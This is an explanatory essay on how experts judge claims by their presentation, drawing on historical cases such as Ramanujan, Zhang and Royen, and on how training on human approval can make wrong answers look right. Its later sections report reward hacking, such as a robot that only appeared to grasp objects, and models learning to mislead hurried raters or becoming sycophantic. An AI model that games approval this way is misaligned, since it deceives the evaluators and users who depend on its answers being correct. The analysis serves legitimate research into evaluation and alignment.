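# Training-induced persuasiveness and the unreliability of surface signs of correctness

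## What are surface signs of correctness, and why did they ever carry information?

An expert who has an hour to judge a long argument for a conclusion her field rejects cannot check every step. She checks the two or three steps she knows how to test and judges the rest partly by how the argument looks: whether the writing is clear, whether the author sounds sure, and whether the definitions and citations are where a careful person would put them. These are surface signs of correctness, which are features of a claim's presentation that a judge can notice without checking the content. The judge is the person or computer model that decides whether an output is correct or good.

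Researchers now study surface signs because of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these programs partly on human approval, and people approve of answers partly for how they look. If such training makes wrong answers look as good as right ones, experts can no longer rely on the surface signs they have always used.

Scott Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008) describes how one reader uses such signs to choose what to read. Several people had asked Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, about a preprint that claimed a fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. He did not find it plausible enough to read. Three commenters thought it looked good, but it contained an error and its author withdrew the claim. Aaronson then listed the signs he uses to decide, in ten minutes or less,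 whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Some require knowledge of the subject, such as a conflict with a known impossibility result. Others are visible on the surface, such as a paper that is not written in TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use, or one that promises a proof in the abstract but offers only "seems to work" in the conclusion. He adds that a correct paper can fail some of these tests and a wrong one can pass all ten.

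He fears both dismissing a real discovery and spending a lifetime checking the work of cranks. Research on language models usually reports the second kind of error as a false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure.

The first error matters most for a correct heterodoxy, meaning a true claim that most experts in the field reject or would not have expected. Experts can usually judge a claim by something better than its presentation. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how a layperson should choose between disagreeing authorities, contrasts the layperson with scientists who assess one another. A scientist starts from her own opinions about the subject, or from those of colleagues she has already assessed. When the claim is a correct heterodoxy,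 both give the wrong answer, because her own opinion and the majority opinion in her field count against it. She cannot simply ignore them, because they are right about most of the strange claims she encounters. She is therefore closer to Goldman's layperson than her training would suggest, and presentation influences her more than it would on a routine question.

### Why presentation can be informative

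Goldman separates two ways in which an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In the direct way, the listener has good reason to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. In the indirect way, she infers from how the speaker argues that the speaker knows the subject, and therefore that the conclusion is probably true. Surface signs work only in the indirect way, so the inference fails whenever something other than competence produced the performance. In Goldman's example, a speaker who answers objections quickly has probably met them before and thought them through, unless she is a trained debater or a well-coached witness.

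Some surface signs indicate competence because they take effort to produce. In the theory of signalling that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, a sign separates able people from less able ones if the able can produce it more easily, so that only they find it worth the trouble. Other signs are by-products of understanding. Someone who understands a proof knows which step is hard and can put the explanation there with almost no extra effort. Using TeX doesn't make a theorem true, but it is also a by-product, since people who have spent years among mathematicians have learned it. Both kinds of sign are informative only as long as they are hard to imitate without competence.

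*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) describes a surface sign that stopped being informative on Freelancer.com, a website where programmers bid for small jobs with a short written proposal. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring a proposal to the job took time, so tailoring predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a $26 lower bid did, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. The estimated correlation between tailoring and ability was 0.55, whereas reputation and the other characteristics that employers could see accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's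 own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied that tool's introduction more closely. The website gave it to subscribers on its more expensive plans in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer opening a private conversation with an applicant) then fell by 52%. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and the correlation also fell for letters written without it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%.

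How much harm this did is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where proposals carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in the actual totals of hiring or job completion, although the jobs could have gone to different people. Scientific arguments are also very different from cover letters, so the mechanism is more likely to apply to them than the percentages are.

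### Diagnostic value

The diagnostic value of a sign is how much it should change a judge's belief. The usual measure comes from medicine. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for eye doctors, define the likelihood ratio of a positive test as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Applied to claims, it is

likelihood ratio = (share of correct claims that show the sign) ÷ (share of wrong claims that show it).

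The judge multiplies her prior odds that the claim is correct by this ratio to get her new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Parikh and colleagues describe a ratio between 1 and 2 as making a minimal difference, one between 2 and 5 a small difference, and one above 10 a large and often conclusive difference.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and a judge approves every answer that looks right. The developer then trains the model further, and it still gets 50 right.

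| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that look right (of 50) | 45 | 48 |
| Wrong answers that look right (of 50) | 20 | 35 |
| Answers approved (of 100) | 65 | 83 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio of "looks right" | 2.25 | 1.37 |
| Approved answers that are correct | 69% | 58% |

The model still gets 50 questions right, but a developer who tracks approval sees it rise from 65 to 83 and concludes that the model has improved. The sign's value as evidence has dropped from the "small" band to the "minimal" one, and a user who relies on approved answers is wrong more often than before.

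Looking wrong is still a bad sign after training, though fewer answers look wrong. Before training, 5 of the 35 answers that looked wrong were correct (14%), compared with 2 of 17 afterwards (12%). The absence of TeX is likewise more informative than its presence. Aaronson guesses, half in jest, that at least 60% of wrong claims of a breakthrough aren't written in TeX. If nearly all correct ones are, using TeX has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 in favor of correctness, while not using it is nearly conclusive evidence of error.

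An even split between right and wrong answers makes the sign look more useful than it is for heterodox claims, which are much less likely to be true to begin with. Suppose that one in twenty heterodox claims that reach the expert is true. With a ratio of 2.25, looking right raises the probability that a claim is true from 5% to about 11%, and with a ratio of 1.37, to about 7%. Even a strong test can leave the probability below one half when it starts low. In an example from Parikh and colleagues, an eye scan with a ratio of 20 raises the probability of glaucoma from 2.5% to only 38%.

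Several weak signs can together be strong evidence if they are independent. If clarity, confidence and apparent rigour each had a likelihood ratio of 2.25, multiplying them would give a combined ratio of more than 11. The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent of one another both among correct claims and among wrong ones. Goldman proves a similar point about witnesses, that a second expert adds no evidence if they are just as likely to echo the first when the claim is false as when it is true. Likewise, if a fluent writer produces all three signs whenever it produces one, a judge who counts them separately counts the same evidence three times.

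### Discrimination and leniency

A judge's false positive rate can rise because the judge has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) or more willing to accept answers in general (leniency), and the two causes call for different remedies. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, separates them by supposing that the judge gives each answer an inner score for how right it seems and approves everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold leads the judge to approve more answers, both correct and wrong. Making every answer seem more right by the same amount has the same effect, even if the threshold stays fixed. Discrimination is the distance between the typical scores of correct and wrong answers, so moving the threshold does not change it.

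In the invented example, both the judge's threshold and her discrimination have changed. The standard version of the theory assumes that the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a judge with the original discrimination who relaxed her threshold until she approved 48 correct answers would also approve about 29 wrong ones. The judge in the table approves 35 wrong ones. Leniency therefore explains about nine of the 15 additional wrong answers she approves, and lost discrimination explains about six.

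If the judge had only become more lenient, she could fix it by raising her threshold. But if she is also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, the same strictness makes her reject more correct answers than before. To get back to 20 wrong approvals, she must cut her correct approvals to about 42, compared with 45 originally. The correct answers she drops plausibly include unorthodox ones, since the field's opinion already counts against them.

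Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 Americans to judge 32 news headlines, half of them false, and gave some of them only six seconds per headline. Under this time pressure, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6%. The hurried participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more inclined to believe what they read. This is evidence against the assumption that haste simply makes people credulous, though judging a headline in six seconds is a poor model of spending an hour on a proof.

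The opposite pattern appears in attempts to teach scepticism. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a re-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham of all the data then available on Bad News, a game meant to help players recognise fake news. In all but two cases, players became more inclined to call headlines false but no better at telling false headlines from true ones. Testing them only on fake headlines would have made this look like a success.

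### How models learn from approval

A language model first learns to predict text. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how it answers. For several years, the best-known part of post-training has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

First, people compare outputs. They see two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Second, developers train a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict those preferences and gives any answer a numerical score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual formula. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

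P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score thus stands in for human approval, at a scale no team of raters could match.

The formula has no term for correctness, which affects the score only as far as the raters noticed and preferred it. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, which may take several experts without a time limit to establish; whether a person with limited time rates it as correct; and what score it gets in training. They cite earlier findings that hurried raters take shortcuts and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Researchers call it reward hacking when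 a model raises its score without getting better at the intended task.

RLHF is now one part of post-training. Lambert describes it as the main method for teaching style and hard-to-specify preferences, alongside a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the newer method, a program checks the outcome, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes RLHF as teaching taste with a learned judge, and the newer method as teaching judgment with a program. Some developers use no learned judge in reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning had an unambiguous automatic check, so its developers did not need a reward model, whose errors might have overwhelmed the training.

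A program passes or fails its tests regardless of how confident the accompanying explanation sounds. In mathematics, formal verification software such as Lean can check a proof step by step. But there is seldom a comparable check for a long argument for an unpopular conclusion in medicine or history, so a developer who wants to reward good arguments in those fields still needs somebody's opinion of them.

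## How have experts recognised correct claims that broke with accepted opinion?

Experts had to rely on their own judgement to assess surprising arguments long before language models existed, and five well-documented cases record what they saw and what they checked. Four come from mathematics, where experts mostly doubted the proof rather than the theorem. For example, number theorists already believed that infinitely many pairs of primes are close together, but they did not expect a lecturer they did not know to prove it. The fifth case, quasicrystals, comes from materials science, and the claim itself contradicted the textbooks.

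All five claims were correct, so the cases can show that a sign led experts to misjudge a true claim, but not how often the same sign helped them reject a false one. A sign's diagnostic value depends on how often wrong claims share it, and historians rarely write about the wrong letters that mathematicians threw away.

### Ramanujan's letter

On 16 January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Hardy's obituary of him, *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), preserves the letter. Almost every surface sign counted against it. Ramanujan earned £20 a year and had no university education. He enclosed pages of theorems without proofs and claimed to have a formula for counting primes with a negligible error. A friend in India recalled that ordinary readers could hardly follow his writing, and that an Indian journal editor had returned one article more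 than once before it was fit to print.

According to the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai (IMSc), Hardy glanced at Ramanujan's letter and dismissed him as a fraud. But the theorems were so strange that only a genius could have faked them, and Hardy began to wonder whether a fraud of genius was more likely than an unknown mathematician of genius. Either could have written the letter, so the answer depended on which was more common. *The Man Behind the Mathematician* reports his conclusion that great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill.

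That evening Hardy went through Ramanujan's formulas with his collaborator J. E. Littlewood, and IMSc reports that they had made up their minds before midnight. There were more than a hundred theorems. Science Musings (1987) describes some as well known and others as new to Hardy, though he could prove them with difficulty. The rest were unlike anything he had seen. Hardy could therefore check the theorems he knew or could prove, then decide how far to trust Ramanujan on the rest. He thought these had to be true because "no one would have had the imagination to invent them".

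Hardy judged Ramanujan correctly, but his argument could not reliably show whether a particular theorem was true. In his obituary of Ramanujan, Hardy called the work on primes that Ramanujan had done in India "definitely wrong". The proofs were invalid, as Hardy had expected, but many of the results were also false. Ramanujan had found the largest term in each of the classical formulas but badly underestimated the remaining error. Hardy noted that another formula from the letters was quite untrue and extremely interesting.

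Hardy's reply asked for proofs many times, as IMSc notes. Ramanujan answered that under his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12, and that anyone who heard this would direct him to the lunatic asylum. (As ordinary addition it is absurd, but mathematicians have consistent ways of assigning that value to the sum.) In his April letter, *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* (1913), he explained that he hesitated to set out his method because it was so new. He asked Hardy to verify the results instead, and to grant that there might be some truth in the method if they agreed with Hardy's own. An expert who cannot follow an unorthodox method can still test it this way if it gives answers she can check by other means.

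### Zhang's paper on prime gaps

In April 2013, Yitang Zhang, a lecturer in his fifties at the University of New Hampshire, sent a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. He had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. "Nobody knew him," the number theorist Peter Sarnak recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang’s Spectacular Mathematical Journey*.

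In this case, presentation helped. According to Quanta Magazine's *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* (2013), the editors hurried the paper along because it was written with "crystalline clarity" and a command of recent work. Friedlander (2015), one of the referees, recounts in *Prime Numbers* that the editor first saw the paper on 22 April and asked for quick opinions. Friedlander replied on the 24th that it looked serious at first glance. The other experts also thought it had a real chance of being correct, but each suggested that somebody else check it. Friedlander and his colleague Henryk Iwaniec at first refused to check it too. They agreed on 4 May, spent very long hours checking every line, and reported on 8 May that the proof was correct.

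Experts could form an opinion in two days because they knew where a proof would have to succeed. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had already devised a method that involves sliding a fixed pattern of numbers along the number line and looking for positions where it contains at least two primes. If there are infinitely many such positions, then infinitely many pairs of primes lie within the width of the pattern. Proving this requires knowing how evenly primes are spread among sequences with a fixed step, such as 2, 7, 12, 17. An established theorem showed that the spread is even, on average, for steps up to about the square root of the numbers in question, and the three had shown that any improvement on the square root would be enough. Work from the 1980s had improved on it, but in a form that did not fit their method. Zhang found a version that could be used with it.

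A reader who knew this history could turn to the part of the paper where Zhang went past the square root and see whether he had a serious idea. His clear writing made that part easier to find and assess, but the proof still needed a line-by-line check. Even after that check, Goldston wrote in *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes* that the 55-page paper was detailed and precise, but he expected a few months of wider scrutiny before mathematicians could fully accept it.

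### Heegner's class number proof

Kurt Heegner waited much longer, and died before his proof was accepted. Patterson's *The life of Kurt Heegner* describes him as a private scholar who never held a university appointment. Heegner's 1952 paper, *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*, answered a question that Carl Friedrich Gauss had raised in 1801. Adding the square root of a negative number to the ordinary fractions produces a system whose whole numbers usually factor into primes in more than one way. Mathematicians knew of nine such systems where factorisation is unique, and had proved in 1934 that there was at most one more. Heegner proved that these nine were the only ones.

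Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, thinks the "amateurish and rather mystical style" of Heegner's paper helps explain why nobody tried very hard to understand it. Bruno Schoeneberg reviewed the paper in 1954 and found the proofs unintelligible in several places. Samuel Patterson reviewed it again in 2011 and concluded that neither Schoeneberg nor the reviewer for *Mathematical Reviews* had made much effort to follow the argument. Heegner used outdated terms and passed quickly over the functions that gave readers the most trouble, apparently because he thought them routine.

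People then passed on a false objection to Heegner's proof. Harold Stark recalls in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems* (2007) hearing that the proof depended on an unproved conjecture by the nineteenth-century mathematician Heinrich Weber, but Heegner had used the conjecture only in other parts of the paper. At a conference in 1963, mathematicians repeated that he was wrong. Stark, then a doctoral student, had come across the paper that year, and in 1966 he solved the problem by his own route. With the theorem no longer in doubt, mathematicians had a reason to look at Heegner's argument again. Birch had also heard that it was wrong. He had to read Weber first, in a language he knew poorly, and by the end of 1967, two years after Heegner's death, he had decided that Heegner was right.

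Heegner's proof was hard to assess for reasons beyond its style. Birch doubts that anyone in 1952 still knew Weber's work well enough to appreciate it. Patterson's review adds that Heegner was the first to use the full strength of Weber's theory to solve an open problem, and that the published accounts of the theory contained mistakes. A careful reader had good reason to hesitate, but the experts who called the proof wrong were mostly repeating one another, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would have been.

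### Royen's inequality

Thomas Royen's case is closer to a controlled comparison, because two experts received the same proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality and treated it differently. The inequality can be explained with darts that land in a bell-curve pattern around the centre of a target, where two convex, symmetrical shapes are drawn around the same centre. It states that the chance of hitting both shapes with one dart is at least the chance of hitting the first multiplied by the chance of hitting the second. Experts had failed to prove it for decades, and some had come to suspect it was false.

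Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) reports that Royen, a 67-year-old retired German statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality in July 2014. He defined a function of the correlation between the variables. With no correlation, it equals the product of the separate probabilities, and with full correlation, it equals the joint probability. He then showed that the function always rises between those two points. He typed the proof in Microsoft Word because he did not know LaTeX.

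Royen emailed his proof to Donald Richards, a statistician who had worked on the problem for 30 years and had recently circulated a failed proof of his own. Richards "knew instantly that it was solved". He helped Royen retype the paper in LaTeX to make it look more professional, but other experts remained dismissive. Bo'az Klartag, a mathematician in Israel, received Royen's proof in 2015 along with two others. He found a mistake in one of the others and set the rest aside for lack of time. Royen had meanwhile published the proof in a little-known journal whose website listed him as an editor, which made the paper look even less credible.

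The proof began to gain attention in December 2015, when Latała and Matlak (2015) rewrote it in *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality*. They called the method "rather simple and elementary" but had found the original hard to follow, partly because Royen had proved a more general result. The published version, Latała and Matlak (2017), describes two other recent attempts to prove the inequality as very long and difficult to check.

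Klartag's decision was reasonable given what he knew, since false proofs of the inequality had appeared repeatedly and he had limited time. He would have done better to start with the shortest paper. Richards had spent decades learning where proofs of the inequality fail, so he could tell from a few pages that this one didn't. Other experts had a reason not to read even that much, because of the word processor used to write the proof and the journal that published it.

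### Quasicrystals

In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, put a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese under an electron microscope. The electrons scattered into a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. The sharp spots meant that the atoms were ordered, and according to accepted theory the atoms in an ordered solid repeat at regular intervals. A repeating arrangement cannot have fivefold or tenfold symmetry, for the same reason that regular pentagons cannot tile a floor.

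The seemingly forbidden pattern could have come from "twins", which are normal crystals that have grown together at angles. Shechtman looked for twins and found none, but his colleagues did not believe him, and his group leader asked him to leave the group. The *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected a paper he wrote with Ilan Blech in 1984. That November a shorter paper, with John Cahn and Denis Gratias as co-authors, appeared in *Physical Review Letters*.

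Other laboratories made the alloy themselves and soon saw the same pattern. Within weeks of the paper, the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of how atoms can have order without repetition. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, continued to argue that the pattern came from twinned crystals. Many crystallographers also remained unconvinced, because they trusted X-rays more than electron microscopes and the first samples were too small for X-rays. By 1987, groups in France and Japan had grown larger samples, and X-rays confirmed the symmetry. Crystallographers later changed their definition of a crystal, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

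Better writing and better-known co-authors helped get Shechtman's paper published, but they did not settle the dispute. Sceptics had named a rival explanation and a measurement they would trust, and other people then made that measurement. Because others had reproduced the result, experts could rely less on Shechtman's reputation and prose. Long historical or philosophical arguments can rarely be checked this way.

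### Aaronson's list, sorted

Aaronson numbers his ten signs of a wrong breakthrough without grouping them, but they divide evenly into signs of presentation and signs of content.

| Signs of presentation | Signs of content |
|---|---|
| 1. The authors don't use TeX | 2. The authors misunderstand the question |
| 5. Firm claims turn into weasel words by the end | 3. The approach would also prove something much stronger, perhaps false |
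| 7. The paper does not build on earlier work, or even cite it | 4. The approach conflicts with a known impossibility result |
| 8. The paper spends pages on standard material | 6. The paper goes straight into technicalities without a new idea |
| 9. The paper dwells on practical or philosophical consequences | 10. The techniques seem too weak for the problem |

The seventh sign is partly about content, since a reader needs to know the field to tell whether a paper really uses the work it cites. In the comments under his post, Aaronson added two more signs. One, also about content, is that the paper never explains how it overcomes the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts. The other is that it does not clearly separate a claim from its proof, which a reader can often see on the page.

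The third sign applies to the preprint that prompted the list. Aaronson links to an argument that the preprint's approach, if sound, would have shown that P = NP. This would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, which most computer scientists believe is false. A reader who noticed the implication could have rejected the paper without finding the faulty step.

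He calls the tenth sign the hardest to apply and often the decisive one. It would have misled a reader of Royen's proof. Experts had been certain that the inequality needed bold new ideas, and Almost Sure's *The Gaussian Correlation Inequality* (2017) names the proof's simplicity as its most surprising feature. Readers can also disagree about whether the sign is present. One commenter thought that a celebrated 2002 paper that gave a fast test for whether a number is prime failed signs 6, 7 and 10. Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a big new idea in it, a reason nobody had tried the idea sooner, and some difficult number theory underneath. He also thought the problem had already been close to a solution. Some elementary proofs succeed where sophisticated ones have failed, and a reader is more justified in believing one if she can explain why everybody missed it.

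### What referees check

Referees have more time than Aaronson's ten minutes, but they also choose what to read. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them journal editors, and collected about 100 technical reports. The interviewees said that refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average, and sometimes weeks. Most journals ask only one referee to check correctness. In a companion article, Greiffenhagen (2023) reports that editors at the top journals first ask senior experts for "quick opinions" on a paper's importance, and send it for a full check only if these are favourable. Zhang's paper did well at this first stage.

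Referees seldom read line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument and go to the places where they expect difficulty. One interviewee opens a 70-page paper at page 37, because he has thought about the problem and knows that "this is where the action has to be". Referees skip steps that seem plausible and slow down where a result looks too strong or a method too weak. When the write-up suddenly becomes careless or less detailed, one interviewee wants to check every word. This referee uses the quality of the prose more to locate possible errors than to judge the paper, which works only if authors write worse where their argument is weaker.

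The checks are also less conclusive than outsiders might think. Referees rarely find a fatal mistake. More often they find a step they cannot follow, and cannot tell whether the author has made an error or they have missed something obvious. Greiffenhagen heard of cases where experts remained unconvinced by a proof for weeks but could not say what was wrong with it. Other mathematicians, or the authors themselves, usually discover serious errors later, when they try to use the result.

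Reputation affects how closely referees check a proof. Greiffenhagen's interviewees give established authors some benefit of the doubt within their own area and check newcomers more strictly. This need not hurt a newcomer whose proof is correct, since a strict referee would eventually find it correct, but it does hurt when the editor cannot find anyone willing to check the proof. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) gave nine mathematicians six arguments, varied the supposed authors, and found that the mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on who had supposedly written them.

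Mathematicians rely even more on other people's checking when they are not refereeing. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, used interviews with nine mathematicians and earlier work to identify three ways of reading a proof: trusting the authority of others who have read it, going line by line, and reading it in modules. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), they surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments, and 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it.

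All of this evidence except the authorship experiment rests on mathematicians' reports about themselves, which may be mistaken. In the same survey, 92% agreed that they commonly skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock (2018) had doubted this after tracking readers' eye movements, but critics replied that the proofs were too short to be realistic. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* therefore tracked experts as they read whole research papers, and again found no evidence of skimming. Referees may be equally unreliable when they explain why a step seemed suspicious.

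### Choosing between experts

Someone who cannot identify the hard step has to judge the people instead. Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree: the arguments they give, how many other experts side with each, what qualified people think of their expertise (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record of being right.

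Goldman calls judging experts by their performance in debate a delicate matter, because practice in debating can make a speaker sound as polished as knowledge does. To allow for this, a listener would need to know how often polished speakers are wrong, which she usually can't find out.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence. She can assess it even if she couldn't judge the claims when the expert made them, because she can check some of them later. She can't work out when the next eclipse will occur, but on the predicted day she can see whether it happens. If an expert has often been right about such things, and most people could not have been, she has reason to trust the expert on matters she can't observe.

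Ramanujan was asking Hardy for this kind of test. Heegner and Royen had more difficulty passing it because each offered a proof of a single famous theorem, and experts had little earlier work by which to judge them. The number of experts on their side and their credentials also counted against them. Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, that left mainly the argument itself, which most experts did not read closely.

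### Outsiders and trained models

A language model that makes a correct claim that breaks with accepted opinion is in some ways like these outsiders. It may have no reputation in the field, and experts may have heard many wrong claims from similar sources. But the signs experts learned to use when judging human outsiders depended on facts about people that may not apply to a model.

One difference from a model trained on human approval is how Ramanujan, Heegner and Royen learned to write. The model's training is much closer to trying out thousands of versions on judges and keeping the ones the judges like. The mathematicians' prose could put off a reader unfairly, but nobody had shaped it to get past her scrutiny.

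Bad mathematics and bad exposition also tended to come from the same people. Someone who had never studied a field seriously was unlikely to know its theorems or its conventions, so their weak argument usually came in a strange format with few references. This made the left-hand column of Aaronson's list useful. A language model has learned the conventions from millions of documents and can follow them whether or not its argument works. If a model's paper follows them, it will pass most of the left-hand column, and only the signs of content can count against it.

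Human outsiders also made few claims. Ramanujan sent Hardy more than a hundred theorems, but he was one man, and Hardy could spend an evening on them. Klartag had time to check only one of three proofs. A model can write far more than three proofs in a day, with almost no effort from the person who sends them. Even if the share of correct proofs stayed the same, experts would have to reject more of them unread.

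People also write to persuade, so the contrast is only partial. Ramanujan's friends helped with the English of his letters, and Richards retyped Royen's proof to make it look professional. Some frauds have been far more skilful. Around 2000 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a series of spectacular results in leading journals. His data were clean and matched what his colleagues hoped to see, and his presentation fooled referees and co-authors for years. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the results. Physicists then noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained identical random noise, and in 2002 an investigating committee found that he had fabricated or misrepresented data in at least 16 instances.

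Honest researchers also learn over a career what referees will accept, so the difference between an outsider and a language model is partly in how much feedback each gets. A mathematician might see a few referee reports a year, while a reward model can score every answer the language model writes in training.

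## Why might training on human approval make answers convincing but not correct?

An AI system trained on human approval can win that approval without doing its task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. The company was training a robot to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips looked better. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

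An error in a long argument can escape a judge in much the same way if finding it takes longer than she has.

### Correctness, approval and score

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: correctness, the approval of people with limited time, and the reward model's score. Training raises the score directly, and the other two rise only if they are connected to it.

Suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two answers to a history question. One is correct but hesitant, and the other is clear and full of references but gets the date of a treaty wrong. She doesn't look up the treaty and prefers the clear answer. The reward model learns from thousands of such choices to give clear answers with references higher scores. It cannot learn from her choice that the date was wrong, because she didn't notice the error.

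During training, polished answers to new questions score higher whether or not they are correct, so the model produces them more often. A new judge is probably as hurried as the original raters and overlooks the same things. She therefore approves more answers than she would have before training, even though the model's knowledge of history has not improved.

The last step can fail because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the language model is trained to raise the score, not to convince the people who will later read its answers. A trick that works on the score may not work on them. They cite a summarising system that learned to score higher on an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries, which any reader would have rejected. Approval rises without correctness only when the reward model and the reader make the same mistakes, which is reasonable to expect because reward models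 learn from people's choices.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry is older than language models. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Paul Christiano, who co-wrote OpenAI's post about the robot, applied the idea to persuasion in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, and that machine learning makes it possible to try an enormous number of strategies. His first example of the contrast between easy and hard goals, which he credits to Wei Dai, is "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true". It is easy to find out whether a listener has changed her mind, but hard to find out whether she now understands the question better.

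Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the score and approval come apart. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then selected or trained language models for high scores from the smaller ones. The large model's rating rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. In the simplest method, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The large model's rating then followed

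R = x(α − βx),

where x measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The rating peaks at x = α/2β. Bigger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could push further before the rating fell.

Random mistakes in the score would not produce this fall. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then choosing answers with higher scores always improves quality on average, but by less than the score suggests. When quality and noise vary equally, quality rises by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but not at ten times the usual length. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, likewise find that the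 outcome depends on how extreme the mismatch between measure and goal can be. In their example of harmful over-optimisation, the mismatch is occasionally enormous.

Gao and colleagues could not observe approval diverging from correctness, because their experiment defined the large model's rating as the truth. They call this the main limitation of their work. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) addresses this divergence more directly. It proves that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, grows under training if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the model already gives. If they are not, the theorem gives no reason to expect sycophancy to grow.

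Real raters do not always create that condition. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A developer therefore has to ask which signs her own raters reward, and on which questions.

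### An illustrative model

A hypothetical example can show when training on approval rewards accuracy. Suppose a judge rejects every unconvincing answer, approves every convincing correct answer, and catches the error in a convincing wrong answer with probability d. She then approves convincing wrong answers with probability 1 − d, so being correct adds only d to a convincing answer's expected reward.

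Suppose also that 70% of the model's answers start out convincing, and that half are correct whether or not they are convincing.

| Share of all answers that the judge approves | d = 0.1 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 66.5% | 49% |
| If 80% are convincing instead of 70% | 76% | 56% |
| If 60% are correct instead of 50% | 67.2% | 53.2% |
| If all are convincing and half are wrong | 95% | 70% |

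When the judge catches one error in ten, making another 10% of answers convincing raises approval by 9.5 points, almost 14 times the 0.7 points gained by making another 10% correct. When she catches six in ten, the gains are 7 points and 4.2. Making answers convincing still raises approval more at first, but once every answer is convincing, the model can gain the remaining 30 points only by being correct more often. With the less observant judge, only five points remain.

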